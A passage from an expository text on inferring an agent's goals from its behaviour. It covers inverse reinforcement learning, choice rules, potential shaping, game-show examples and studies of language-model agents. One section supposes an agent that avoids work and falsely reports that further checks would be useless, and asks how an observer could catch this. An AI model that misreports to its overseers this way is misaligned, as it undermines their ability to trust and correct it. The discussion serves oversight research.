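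Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this problem affects all the standard choice rules. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. The inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the observer's error about the transition probabilities. They note that restricting the family of reward functions may avoid this worst case. The restriction only helps if the agent's actual goal belongs to that family.

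### Predicting a grounded agent after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an easier problem, in which the observer knows the agent's goal but not its world model. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of its environment and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict what the agent will decide after the environment changes.

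The central assumption, called grounding, is that in the observed environment the agent has the correct probabilities for what follows each of its decisions. This is reasonable for an agent that has learned by trial and error there. Grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects after the environment changes, because two causal models can make all the same predictions in the old environment but different ones in the new one.

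An observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d has higher expected utility in the changed environment under every world model that fits the observations. If d* has the highest expected utility under even one of those models, the agent might have that model, so d* remains possible.

The main theorem covers changes that fix a variable Z, such as a patient's blood pressure, at a value z. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent sees some context c before deciding. For decision d, let

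- m be the average utility observed when the context is c and Z happens to equal z,
- p be the probability of c and z occurring together,
- q be the probability that Z does not equal z.

Let m*, p* and q* be the same quantities for d*. The observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

m·p / (p + q) − (m*·p* + q*) / (p* + q*) > 0

The first term is the lowest expected utility that any grounded world model can give d after the change, and the second is the highest that any can give d*. The observations show how each decision turns out when Z already equals z, but not how the other cases would turn out if Z were forced to z. The theorem therefore assigns those other cases utility 0 for d and utility 1 for d*, and d must still have the higher expected utility.

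Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its patients are about to start a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to a level 40 percent of them already have. There is no further context, so p + q = 1 and the fractions disappear.

| | Successes among the 40% already at that level | Possible successes among the other 60% | Possible success rate after the change |
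|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 (half of them) | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 (all of them) | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

In the worst case for treatment 1, its success rate minus treatment 0's is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate minus treatment 1's is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the same observations perfectly. Under one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80 percent of patients after the change and treatment 0 for 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

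An observer who assumes that the AI knows the true model can therefore misjudge its goals. Suppose the first model is true, but the AI believes the second, which all its past experience supports. The AI may then prescribe treatment 0 after the change because it wants its patients to recover, and the observer will conclude that it doesn't want them to.

Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −1 and 1. The observations still narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, whatever the AI's internal design. With more favourable data, the observer can make a firm prediction. If 90 percent of patients already had the new blood pressure, and the treatments succeeded at the same rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed for at least 90 percent of patients after the change and treatment 0 for at most 55 percent. A grounded AI would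 then never choose treatment 0. Under these success rates, the observer can make this prediction whenever more than two thirds of patients are already at the new level. The observer can therefore predict best from the AI's behaviour when the new situation resembles common cases in the old one.

Relaxing the assumptions weakens the bounds. Bellot and colleagues recalculated them for an AI whose probabilities may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the lower bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. For an AI that pursues its own notion of health, which is present in at least 90 percent of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the bounds were −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between the AI's notion and the measured outcome, both bounds drop to −1 and the observations are useless. The same happens if the AI learns that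 something about blood pressure has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed. This case seems common for deployed agents, which regularly face situations that differ from their tests in ways nobody has listed.

### Information missing from the record

So far the observer and the agent have had the same information, but often the agent saw something that the record leaves out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard IRL method will infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25 percent of the time. Under a common choice rule, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the odds of choosing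 one over the other, so the three-to-one split gives B an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1, which is wrong for both groups of patients.

A language-model agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose it skips its tests in a quarter of its runs, and in those runs an earlier message told it that another system would test the code after submission. An observer who sees only the task descriptions and the actions will infer that the agent places little value on correct code, or that it is careless. An observer who also sees the message can tell that the agent acted sensibly in every run. Small differences in the wording of a prompt can mislead an observer in the same way if the observer treats the prompts as the same situation.

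Benac and colleagues measure how much information would have to be missing from the dataset for the recorded decisions to make sense. They first find the reward function that best explains the actions from the recorded observations alone. They then hold that function fixed and look for the smallest adjustment to the rewards in each episode that makes the actions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the decision-makers knew a lot that the dataset doesn't contain, and the locations of the adjustments suggest where that knowledge mattered.

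The first tests used simulated navigation tasks with deliberately hidden information. In one task, the agent received a hidden signal indicating whether to turn left or right at a certain point. Standard IRL correctly predicted 68 percent of the actions around that point, while the adjusted version predicted more than 99 percent. The average adjustment was 1.2 for this task, 1.1 when one signal governed two turns, and 2.7 when two independent signals governed the two turns. The adjustment therefore depended on the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions.

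Another test used real records of doctors treating low blood pressure in intensive care. When the data included only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements with little relevance to treatment barely changed it, at 13.6, while adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.6. Even with all the measurements, standard IRL predicted only 63 percent of the doctors' actions, compared with 89 percent with the adjustments. This fits the idea that doctors see things at the bedside that aren't recorded in the database.

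However, the method can't establish that information was missing. Each adjustment is mathematically a change in the reward function for one episode, so an agent with a different goal in that episode would produce the same result. Benac and colleagues choose between the two explanations by assuming that the doctors are competent and want what is best for the patient. That is a fair assumption about doctors, but an observer trying to find out what an AI agent wants can't assume the same about the agent.

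The developer of an AI agent can handle this problem better than a hospital researcher can, because the agent's inputs are text and other data that the developer can store in full. The developer can also rerun the agent with one message removed. If the agent in the example runs its tests whenever the message about the other system is absent, the message explains the difference, and the developer doesn't need to infer a second goal. Removing a message works only if someone suspects the right one, and a long session may contain thousands of messages.

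### Recovering the agent's beliefs

If we had known Susanne's γ, we could have inferred her expectations from her refusal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. It infers the world model from a policy and a set of known goals, whereas IRL infers the goal from a policy and a world model.

In their method, an observer gives the agent a series of goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and watches which one it tries. A capable agent will tend to try the likelier one, so its choices reveal how it ranks their probabilities. By varying the alternatives, the observer can also estimate the values of those probabilities. The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better at goals with many successive steps. If an agent achieves every goal of up to 51 steps at least 90 percent as often as the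 best possible agent, their theorem implies that the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.11. The observer learns nothing this way from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, since it can act perfectly without knowing these probabilities.

The theorem concerns the environment's true probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own probabilities, even if they are wrong, as long as the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

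Using this to infer goals is circular, since it requires known goals to begin with. A developer might get around this by instructing the agent to pursue a series of chosen goals, inferring its beliefs from its behaviour, and then using those beliefs to interpret what it does when its goal is in doubt. This would work only if the agent really pursues the goals it is given and has the same beliefs in both settings.

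It would be simpler to ask the agent what it expects. If Susanne had said before her decision that she expected the banker to offer the full average next, the bound of 1.54 would rest on her own estimate instead of the observer's. We could ask the coding agent for its chance of success now and after another round of checks, and use its answer to choose between 0.001 and 0.006 as the lower bound on the penalty for each minute. Asking can also reveal a misunderstanding that the observer would never have thought of. The developer can then compare the agent's stated probabilities with how often its checks help.

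But even an accurate answer may not be the belief the agent acts on. Training shapes both what a model writes about its chances and what it does, and the two can be inconsistent. An agent could correctly report 0.93 and still act as if further checks were pointless. The observer would then overestimate how much it dislikes spending time. Asking can also change the behaviour, since an agent that has just estimated the benefit of another check may decide to run one. Asking a separate copy of the agent, with the same context, avoids this. One answer also doesn't supply a whole world model. To value a refusal in round seven, we would need Susanne's expectations for every set of prizes that might remain in rounds eight and nine.

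The hardest case is an agent with a reason to mislead. Whether it has one depends on its goal, which is what the observer is trying to find out. For instance, an agent that wants to avoid work could falsely say that further checks would achieve nothing. If the observer believes it, the agent's early stopping will look like a reasonable decision by an agent that cares about success. Decoding beliefs from the model's internal activity might expose the false answer. Bets that reward honest reports might also expose it, but their designer has to know something the agent values.

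## Whether the agent plans as the method assumes

An observer who knows what an agent expects must still assume something about how it uses those expectations. Backward induction assumes the agent looks ahead to the end of the problem and makes no mistakes. People often don't plan this well, and a model trained on rewards may have learned rules of thumb instead of planning.

### Three readings of one refusal

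Consider again the contestant in Korsos and Polson's example who refuses $241.25 with $750, $500 and $25 left. The bound on her γ depends on how far ahead she looked:

| How she decides | What she weighs against $241.25 | Highest γ that fits the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to the end | the next offer, or playing on if that is better | 4.60 |
| Looks one offer ahead | the next offer | 4.55 |
| Ignores later offers | an equal chance of each prize | 0.88 |

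The first two bounds are close because planning further ahead changes her decision only if $750 and $500 remain. A contestant who ignores later offers sees a one in three chance of going home with $25, so she must be fairly tolerant of risk to refuse the offer.

If the observer doesn't know which description is right, the safe assumption depends on whether the contestant refuses or accepts. After a refusal, γ is below 4.60 for all three kinds of contestant, though this rules out little. After an acceptance, the bounds become lower bounds, and the observer can safely say only that γ is above 0.88. An observer who assumed full planning would report that γ is above 4.60 when it might be 1.

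The same problem affects estimates from whole samples. Bombardini and Trebbi fitted the same choices twice, once for contestants who ignore later offers and once for contestants who plan to the end. These are their average values of γ, with a year's income counted as wealth:

| Edition | Ignoring later offers | Planning to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| US | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Netherlands | 0.38 | 2.00 |

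A few refusals in the third round, where the planning model is least reliable, raise the Dutch figure. Without them it is 1.42, which is still almost four times the figure for contestants who ignore later offers.

### Allowing for mistakes

The usual repair is to let the agent make errors. In the most common version, the probability of each action is proportional to an exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a))

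Q(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices become closer to optimal. The agent picks the worse of two options less often as the gap between their Q-values grows.

The units of Q affect the predicted probability of a choice. The table shows the probability of refusing the offer of €180 in favour of the coin toss for €100 or €400, first with values in units of utility (β = 10) and then with values as sure sums of money (β = 0.05 per euro).

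| γ | Values in utility | Values in sure sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 74% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 4% |

In the first version, an extremely cautious agent gambles half the time. Power utility with a high γ gives all these sums almost the same utility, so the rule makes both choices about equally likely. A record with 50 percent refusals would fit γ = 2, γ = 5 and everything above. Sure sums avoid this problem because refusals become steadily rarer as γ rises.

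The rule also can't separate the strength of an agent's preferences from how reliably it chooses, because doubling every Q and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A careless agent with strong preferences can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a careful agent with weak ones.

A more serious limitation is that the rule still assumes the agent knows the correct Q-values, including the value of everything it might do later. The rule only adds random noise to the choices of an agent that plans correctly, so it can't represent an agent whose planning errors consistently go in one direction.

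### A test with the same goal and different planning

A game on the American show *The Price Is Right* makes it possible to separate the two kinds of failure. In the Showcase Showdown, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. Each may spin once, or spin twice and add the results. Whoever comes closest to 100 without going over advances to a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Backward induction gives each player a rule for when to stop. Over the period of the study, the first player should have spun again after a first spin below 70. The second player, if already ahead of the first, should have spun again after a first spin below 60.

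Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues studied 10,071 rounds of the game in *High-stakes failures of backward induction*. Most decisions were easy, and contestants usually got them right. In close decisions, the first player should have spun again 49 percent of the time but did so only 23 percent of the time. For the second player, the figures were 46 and 40 percent. With typical recent prizes, a first player who mistakenly stopped at 60 gave up about $1,189 in expected winnings.

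The exponential rule alone didn't explain first players' choices. In close decisions, they spun again 22 percentage points less often than the model predicted, even though the model allowed for random errors.

They compared two further explanations. The first is about the players' goal, which may include a particular dislike of knocking themselves out by going over 100. The second is about planning, since the first player may think only about beating the second and forget about the third. The two models did about equally well on the first player's close decisions, predicting 81.5 and 81.7 percent correctly. An observer with only those decisions could have concluded that contestants would pay about $800 to avoid knocking themselves out.

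The second player's decisions distinguished the explanations. A dislike of going over 100 should affect her too, but limited foresight should not, because she only needs to look one player ahead. The model with the dislike predicted only 70 percent of her close decisions, while the model with limited foresight predicted 80 percent. Adding the dislike to the limited-foresight model did not significantly improve it in the main analysis, although it helped a little under some other assumptions, such as strong risk aversion.

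According to the limited-foresight model, about 41 percent of decisions came from looking only one player ahead. The share fell from 65 percent in the earliest of four periods to 18 percent in the latest, which suggests that contestants learned from watching the show. Because Klein Teeselink and colleagues had only one decision per person, they couldn't tell whether some contestants always looked one player ahead or all of them sometimes did.

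### How much damage a wrong choice rule does

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate analysed how far an agent can depart from the choice rule the observer assumes before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. Some mistakes do no harm. If the agent follows the exponential rule and the observer only has the wrong β, the inferred rewards are too large or too small, but they still rank all policies correctly.

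An observer who only wants to know the best policy for the agent's goal can tolerate more mismatch between how the agent plans and how the method assumes it does. The exponential rule gives the right answer as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the pattern of its errors otherwise. Players in the Showcase Showdown did not always meet this condition. When spinning again was the better choice in a close decision, fewer than half of the first players did it.

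A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or 8 one step later, and its δ is 0.5. The later reward is worth 4 to it now, so it takes the 5. An observer who assumes δ = 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is worth less than 5/0.9, or about 5.6. If someone then offers both rewards immediately, the observer can't even be sure that the agent will choose the 8. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard choice rules, an error in δ can lead the observer to the wrong best policy. (Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even under a correct choice rule, which is a separate problem.)

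### A policy alone cannot separate goals from planning

The second player's decisions were useful because Klein Teeselink and colleagues assumed that she wanted the same things as the first player. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer always needs some assumption of this kind. They treat an agent as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, where the planner turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. For a contestant who refuses every offer, all of these pairs fit:

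- a competent planner with a strong taste for gambling
- a planner that always picks the worst option for its goal, with exactly the opposite tastes
- a planner that refuses every offer regardless of its goal, with any goal at all
- a planner that considers only the present action, with a reward for each refusal

More data can't help. The pairs produce the same policy, so they agree about every possible offer, including those nobody has made yet.

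Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for a policy has a million bits. The third pair takes those million bits plus a few more to specify that the planner ignores its goal. No pair can be much shorter than a million bits, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. The third pair is therefore almost as simple as possible, and so are versions of the second and fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair we would consider correct to be longer, since it also contains information about which of the agent's choices are mistakes.

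This last step is weaker than the rest, because the proof shows that the odd pairs are nearly as short as possible but not that the sensible pair is much longer. If the most compact way to produce the policy is to write down a goal and a planner and run the planner on the goal, the sensible pair may be just as short. The lengths would then differ by only a few bits, and that difference would depend on the programming language, so simplicity would give no good reason to either reject or choose the sensible pair.

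Even if all the pairs predict the same behaviour, the distinction between them matters once the planner changes, though not to an observer who only wants to predict this policy. With more time to think, a competent gambler will gamble more skilfully, whereas a planner that ignores its goal will keep refusing. A developer who expects the next version of a model to have the same goal and plan better needs to know which pair is right.

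The developer can partly get around this problem by varying the planning and leaving the rest of the task alone, for example by letting the model reason for longer or giving it a worked-out plan. Choices that change were probably mistakes, and the rest are better evidence about the goal. This assumes that extra help with planning doesn't change the agent's goal, which is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be derived from the policy itself. But it is a much weaker assumption than perfect planning, and it seems reasonable for most AI agents.

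### How closely language models follow a solved policy

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) directly compared language models' choices with dynamic programming on a simulated coding task. The task has 46 states, and each move takes some minutes of work. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description of the task and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes. The researchers solved the task once with these estimates and once with the true probabilities. They also asked language models to choose a move in each state themselves.

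| Who chose the moves | States that matched the solved policy | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming, with either set of probabilities | – | 29.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, quick judgment | 54% | 32.96 |
| Claude Opus 5, after reasoning | 59% | 32.21 |

Wrong beliefs can't account for the gap, since the model's own estimates were good enough to produce a policy as cheap as the one from the true probabilities. The models had the information and didn't make full use of it. (The reasoned choices came from an older model, so the last row may understate what reasoning can do.)

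The models' choices differed from the solved policy in about 20 of the 46 states, yet their tasks took only 8 to 10 percent longer. Many of the differences must have added little time or occurred in states that rarely came up. An observer who assumed exact optimality would still treat every difference as evidence that the model had a goal other than finishing quickly. The exponential rule would better handle the differences that added little time, because it treats errors as likely when two moves are nearly equal.

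The same study has evidence from a customer-service benchmark in which the agent has to diagnose a problem with a customer's phone by asking the customer to check one setting after another. On one set of 114 tasks, the open-weights model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33. In 73 of its 81 failures, it handed the customer to a human while useful steps remained. Someone applying a simple inversion would conclude that the model dislikes long conversations.

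Vatsa and Eiers's other conditions count against this. On a different set of 114 tasks, they changed how much help the model had with planning:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B on its own | 31 |
| With its reasoning mode on | 62 |
| With the solved order of checks and procedures in the prompt | 69 |
| With both | 103 |

The improvement suggests that most of the failures came from poor planning, since a model whose goal was to get rid of its customers could have kept handing them over in every condition. This isn't proof, because a model may also treat a checklist as an instruction to keep going.

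An agent can get good results even if some details of its policy aren't optimal. Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all the tasks on its own, but its order of checks didn't follow how often each fault occurred. Success in this benchmark depends on making all the checks, and their order has little effect. When Vatsa and Eiers had a program choose the checks and Qwen handle the rest, the system solved 102 tasks with the calculated order and 97 with a random one. Training that rewards only solved tasks does little to teach a model the best order, so the order reveals little about the model's goals. If we assumed that the order was optimal, we might mistakenly infer that the model considered some rare faults especially important.

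### Inferring values from moves in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to a language model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The researchers looked for state values that would explain its moves, assuming that it followed the exponential rule and compared only the states it could reach in one step. They calculated these values from the model's internal activity, so the method used more than behaviour.

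The fitted values correctly predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves in new states when it had to answer immediately, and 45.2 percent when it could reason first. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25 percent. Okcu and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference between the two conditions, because the immediate answers were heavily skewed towards certain directions.

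In a control experiment on a four-room grid, the researchers kept the same inputs and fitting procedure but replaced the language model's moves with those of a shortest-path planner. Accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The method can therefore recover usable values when the moves come from a planner, and the language model's own moves fit the assumed rule much less well. This is hard to reconcile with Arghal and colleagues' finding that about 99 percent of the same model's moves were optimal in a maze with a key and a door. However, the grids were different, and the low scores probably reflect the fitting method as well as the model.

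In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer who accepted that report and assumed the model acted exactly optimally would have to conclude that it wanted to hit the wall. Three cases are only an illustration, but they show why a simple inversion can give the wrong goal even when the agent's beliefs are accurate.

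Okcu and colleagues also found that the choice depends heavily on the written reasoning. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model gave that other move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.70, the inserted sentence switched its preference every time.

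A language model picks each word with probabilities proportional to exponentials of internal scores. This has the same form as the exponential rule, but the scores rate possible next words rather than whole actions. After a long stretch of reasoning, the chosen action often has a probability close to 1, because the randomness entered earlier, when the model started on one line of reasoning rather than another. An observer should therefore estimate β by rerunning the whole decision many times and counting the actions. Using the final probabilities instead would make the model look far more reliable than it is.

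### The useless key again

Arghal and colleagues ran a further test on the model that collected a key in 17 percent of runs although there was no door to open. They built a maze with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. If it would otherwise have taken each route equally often, the exponential rule gives a key a value of ln(0.673/0.327), or about 0.72 in units of 1/β, so the inversion counts collecting keys among the model's goals.

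There are at least two other explanations. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have believed that the key could be useful. Or it may have learned in training to go towards keys without weighing the benefit. Since the detour carried no penalty in the two-route maze, even a slight habit could have determined the model's choice.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the maze and the prompt. If the model values keys, it should collect them less often as the detour gets longer, but should still collect them when the prompt makes clear that they do nothing. If it falsely believes that keys are useful, it should stop collecting them after that clarification. If it has a habit tied to the word "key", it should collect the same object less often when the object has a meaningless name.

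Arghal and colleagues ran one set of tests of this kind. They rotated, reflected and transposed their ordinary mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a significant effect on how well the model did. If the model had an extra goal, such as a liking for a particular corner, turning the maze round should have affected its performance. Larger mazes and more walls led to more mistakes, as we would expect from limited planning.

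### Inability and lack of motivation

When an agent does worse than the best possible policy, it may be unable to do better, or it may not be trying. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to distinguish the two. They test a model on the separate skills that a task requires and use the results to predict how well it would do if it used those skills fully. They then compare the prediction with its actual performance. Most of the models did worse than predicted. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from poor performance.

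To see how this helps with inversion, suppose an agent must buy from the cheapest of ten suppliers, whose prices are spread evenly between €100 and €200. In separate tests, it has no trouble requesting quotes or recognising the lowest one. If it used these skills fully, it would pay about €109 on average, compared with €150 for choosing at random. In the task, it requests only three quotes and pays €125 on average. It achieves about 61 percent of the saving within its abilities, so inability is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

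The agent's behaviour still fits either a planner that decides on the number of quotes in advance or a habit of asking for three. A third quote saves €8.33 on average and a fourth would save another €5, so a planner that stops at three must count each quote as a cost of between €5 and €8.33. We could tell the two apart by spreading the prices between €100 and €1,100. Even the tenth quote would then save about €9, so a planner with the inferred cost should request all ten, while an agent with the habit would still request three.

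Testing skills separately can miss a failure of planning. An agent may be able to do every step and still be bad at combining them, as the models in Vatsa and Eiers's simulation were. Its poor performance on the whole task would then look like a lack of motivation.

### When a learned policy is close enough

For the method to work, a learned policy only has to make roughly the same choices as a planner with the same goal would, in the situations the observer uses. It doesn't have to carry out backward induction. How closely the choices must match depends on the question the observer wants to answer.

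Susanne's eighth round gives an idea of the sensitivity. Her refusal of €75,300 puts γ below 1.54 if she made no mistakes and expected offers equal to the average prize. Now suppose she might refuse even when continuing was worth a little less to her than the offer:

| Largest mistake allowed | Highest γ that fits the refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 1.54 |
| 5% of the offer | 2.35 |
| 10% of the offer | 3.32 |

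The language models in the simulated coding task lost 8 to 10 percent over a whole task. Their losses on single decisions could have been smaller or larger, but errors of about that size would make a close decision like Susanne's nearly useless for measuring γ. They would matter much less for judging whether an agent wants the money at all, because a small planning error can't explain turning down €75,300 for a one in three chance of €1.

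The observer can also choose decisions that need little planning. At the last offer in *Deal or No Deal*, for example, all three contestants in the table at the start of this section would make the same comparison. For an AI agent, a developer can build one-choice tasks and state their consequences in the prompt. These tasks provide no evidence about goals that become apparent only over many steps.

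On longer tasks, the agent is most likely to plan much as the method assumes where it had plenty of practice in training and where better choices clearly led to higher scores. The developer can check by changing the stakes, as in the examples of the coding agent and the ten suppliers. If the agent's choices shift where a planner's would, and more time to reason doesn't change them much, the inversion is reasonably reliable for tasks of that kind. Otherwise, the observer can try several choice rules and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

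## When the whole reward function is unknown

Even if the observer is right about a contestant's beliefs and planning, the bounds on γ still depend on the assumption that she wants only money. This is hard to believe, because in the last round of *Deal or No Deal*, Susanne and Frank both refused offers that any risk-averse person who cares only about money would accept.

### Enjoyment as a second motive

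Susanne turned down €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. If money was all she wanted, her γ was 0 or less. Korsos and Polson suggest that she may also have enjoyed playing on, with the audience cheering and the cameras running. They add an amount b, the value in euros of playing the last round, to both prizes. She should then refuse if

u(125,000) ≤ ½u(100,000 + b) + ½u(150,000 + b)

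With γ = 1.541, the highest value that fitted her round-eight refusal, b = €3,762 is enough. The same calculation works for Frank, who refused €6,000 in favor of an even chance of €10 or €10,000. The table gives the smallest b that explains each refusal.

| γ | Susanne | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| −0.36 | €0 | €0 |
| 0 | €0 | €995 |
| 1 | €2,475 | €2,802 |
| 2 | €4,815 | €3,822 |

Each refusal now fits a range of combinations of risk tolerance and enjoyment. Frank may have been a gambler who cared only about money, or a fairly cautious man who was enjoying himself.

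The bound of 1.541 on γ also depends on assuming that Susanne didn't enjoy playing, and gained nothing but money by refusing €75,300 in round eight. If each further round was worth €4,815 to her, γ = 2 fits both that refusal and her last refusal. If each was worth €25,000, any γ fits, because even the worst result of refusing would leave her no worse off than accepting. Such a large figure is implausible, but her choices don't rule it out, so the observer needs other information to limit b.

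The explanations predict different choices. If all the sums in Susanne's last round were ten times larger, a woman with γ = 1.541 and €3,762 of enjoyment would take the €1,250,000, while a woman with a γ below 0 would refuse again.

Adding a second motive to the model can also hide a mistake in the observer's assumptions. No cost per minute explains all three choices of the coding agent that ran one five-minute check, skipped a second and later ran a twenty-minute check. Suppose we also allow a fixed cost for each check, however long it takes. Then an agent with no cost per minute and a cost of between 0.03 and 0.10 per check would make all three choices. The feasible set is no longer empty, so the observer loses the warning that something was wrong, even if the agent really skipped the second check out of a habit of checking once.

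### Rewards that make a policy optimal

An observer may be unable to list an AI agent's possible motives, and may want to consider every possible reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They studied problems with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

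Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − δP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − δP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each starting state when the agent follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

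A constant reward always satisfies it. If every state gives the same reward, every state also has the same total, and it makes no difference where the agent goes. Both sides of the inequality are zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. (This assumes that the process never ends. In a stopping problem, a constant reward for each step is a taste for long games, like the one that the model in the first section might have learned.)

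For example, an agent might move between two rooms by pressing a left or a right button at each step. Each button takes it to the room on that side, or keeps it there if it is already there. If the agent always presses the right button, the inequality requires only that the right room's reward be at least as large as the left room's. Rewards of 1 for the right room and 0 for the left satisfy this, as do 5 and 5, or −1 and −100.

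Ng and Russell chose, from the many solutions, the reward function that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. But the preference for a large separation comes from the researcher and isn't evidence about the agent. If rewards may also depend on actions, there are even more solutions. Cao and colleagues point out that we can then explain the agent's choices by assuming it gets a positive reward for whatever it did and zero for everything else.

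### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look like quite different goals but lead to the same choices. The best-known way to construct them is potential shaping, which Ng and two colleagues introduced in 1999. We assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the earlier two-room example, δ = 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that starts in the right room. We give the left room a potential of 0 and the right room a potential of 10 or 20.

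| Move | Original reward | Potential of 10 | Potential of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from left to right | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Stay in the right room | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Go from right to left | 1 | −9 | −19 |

The original agent gets a reward for being in the right room. With a potential of 10, the agent gets a reward for entering that room and a penalty for leaving it, but nothing for being there. With a potential of 20, it gets a penalty for being there and a larger one for leaving. All three agents go to the right room and stay.

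They do so because the extra rewards cancel. The agent receives δΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to δΦ(s′). Over an endless path, only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's choices can't change it. From the left room, for example, going right and staying there is worth 9 in all three columns.

Shaping accounts for only some of the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every reward function with the same optimal actions as the original. Each such function can be built by assigning any number Ψ(s) to each state. For each optimal action, the expected reward plus δ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must fall short of Ψ(s), by any amount. These shortfalls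 add ambiguity beyond shaping because the choices of an agent that never errs don't show how bad the alternatives were.

### What an agent's errors reveal

An agent that sometimes errs gives more away. Under the exponential choice rule, the frequency of each action indicates how much worse it is than the best one. Cao and colleagues use a version of the rule in which the agent also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. They prove that the reward functions that fit a known policy π are exactly those of the form

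R(s, a) = (1/β)·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − δ·(average of v over the next states)

Here v(s) is the total value of being in state s, and the observer can choose it freely. Each choice of v gives one reward function that reproduces the policy perfectly.

With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

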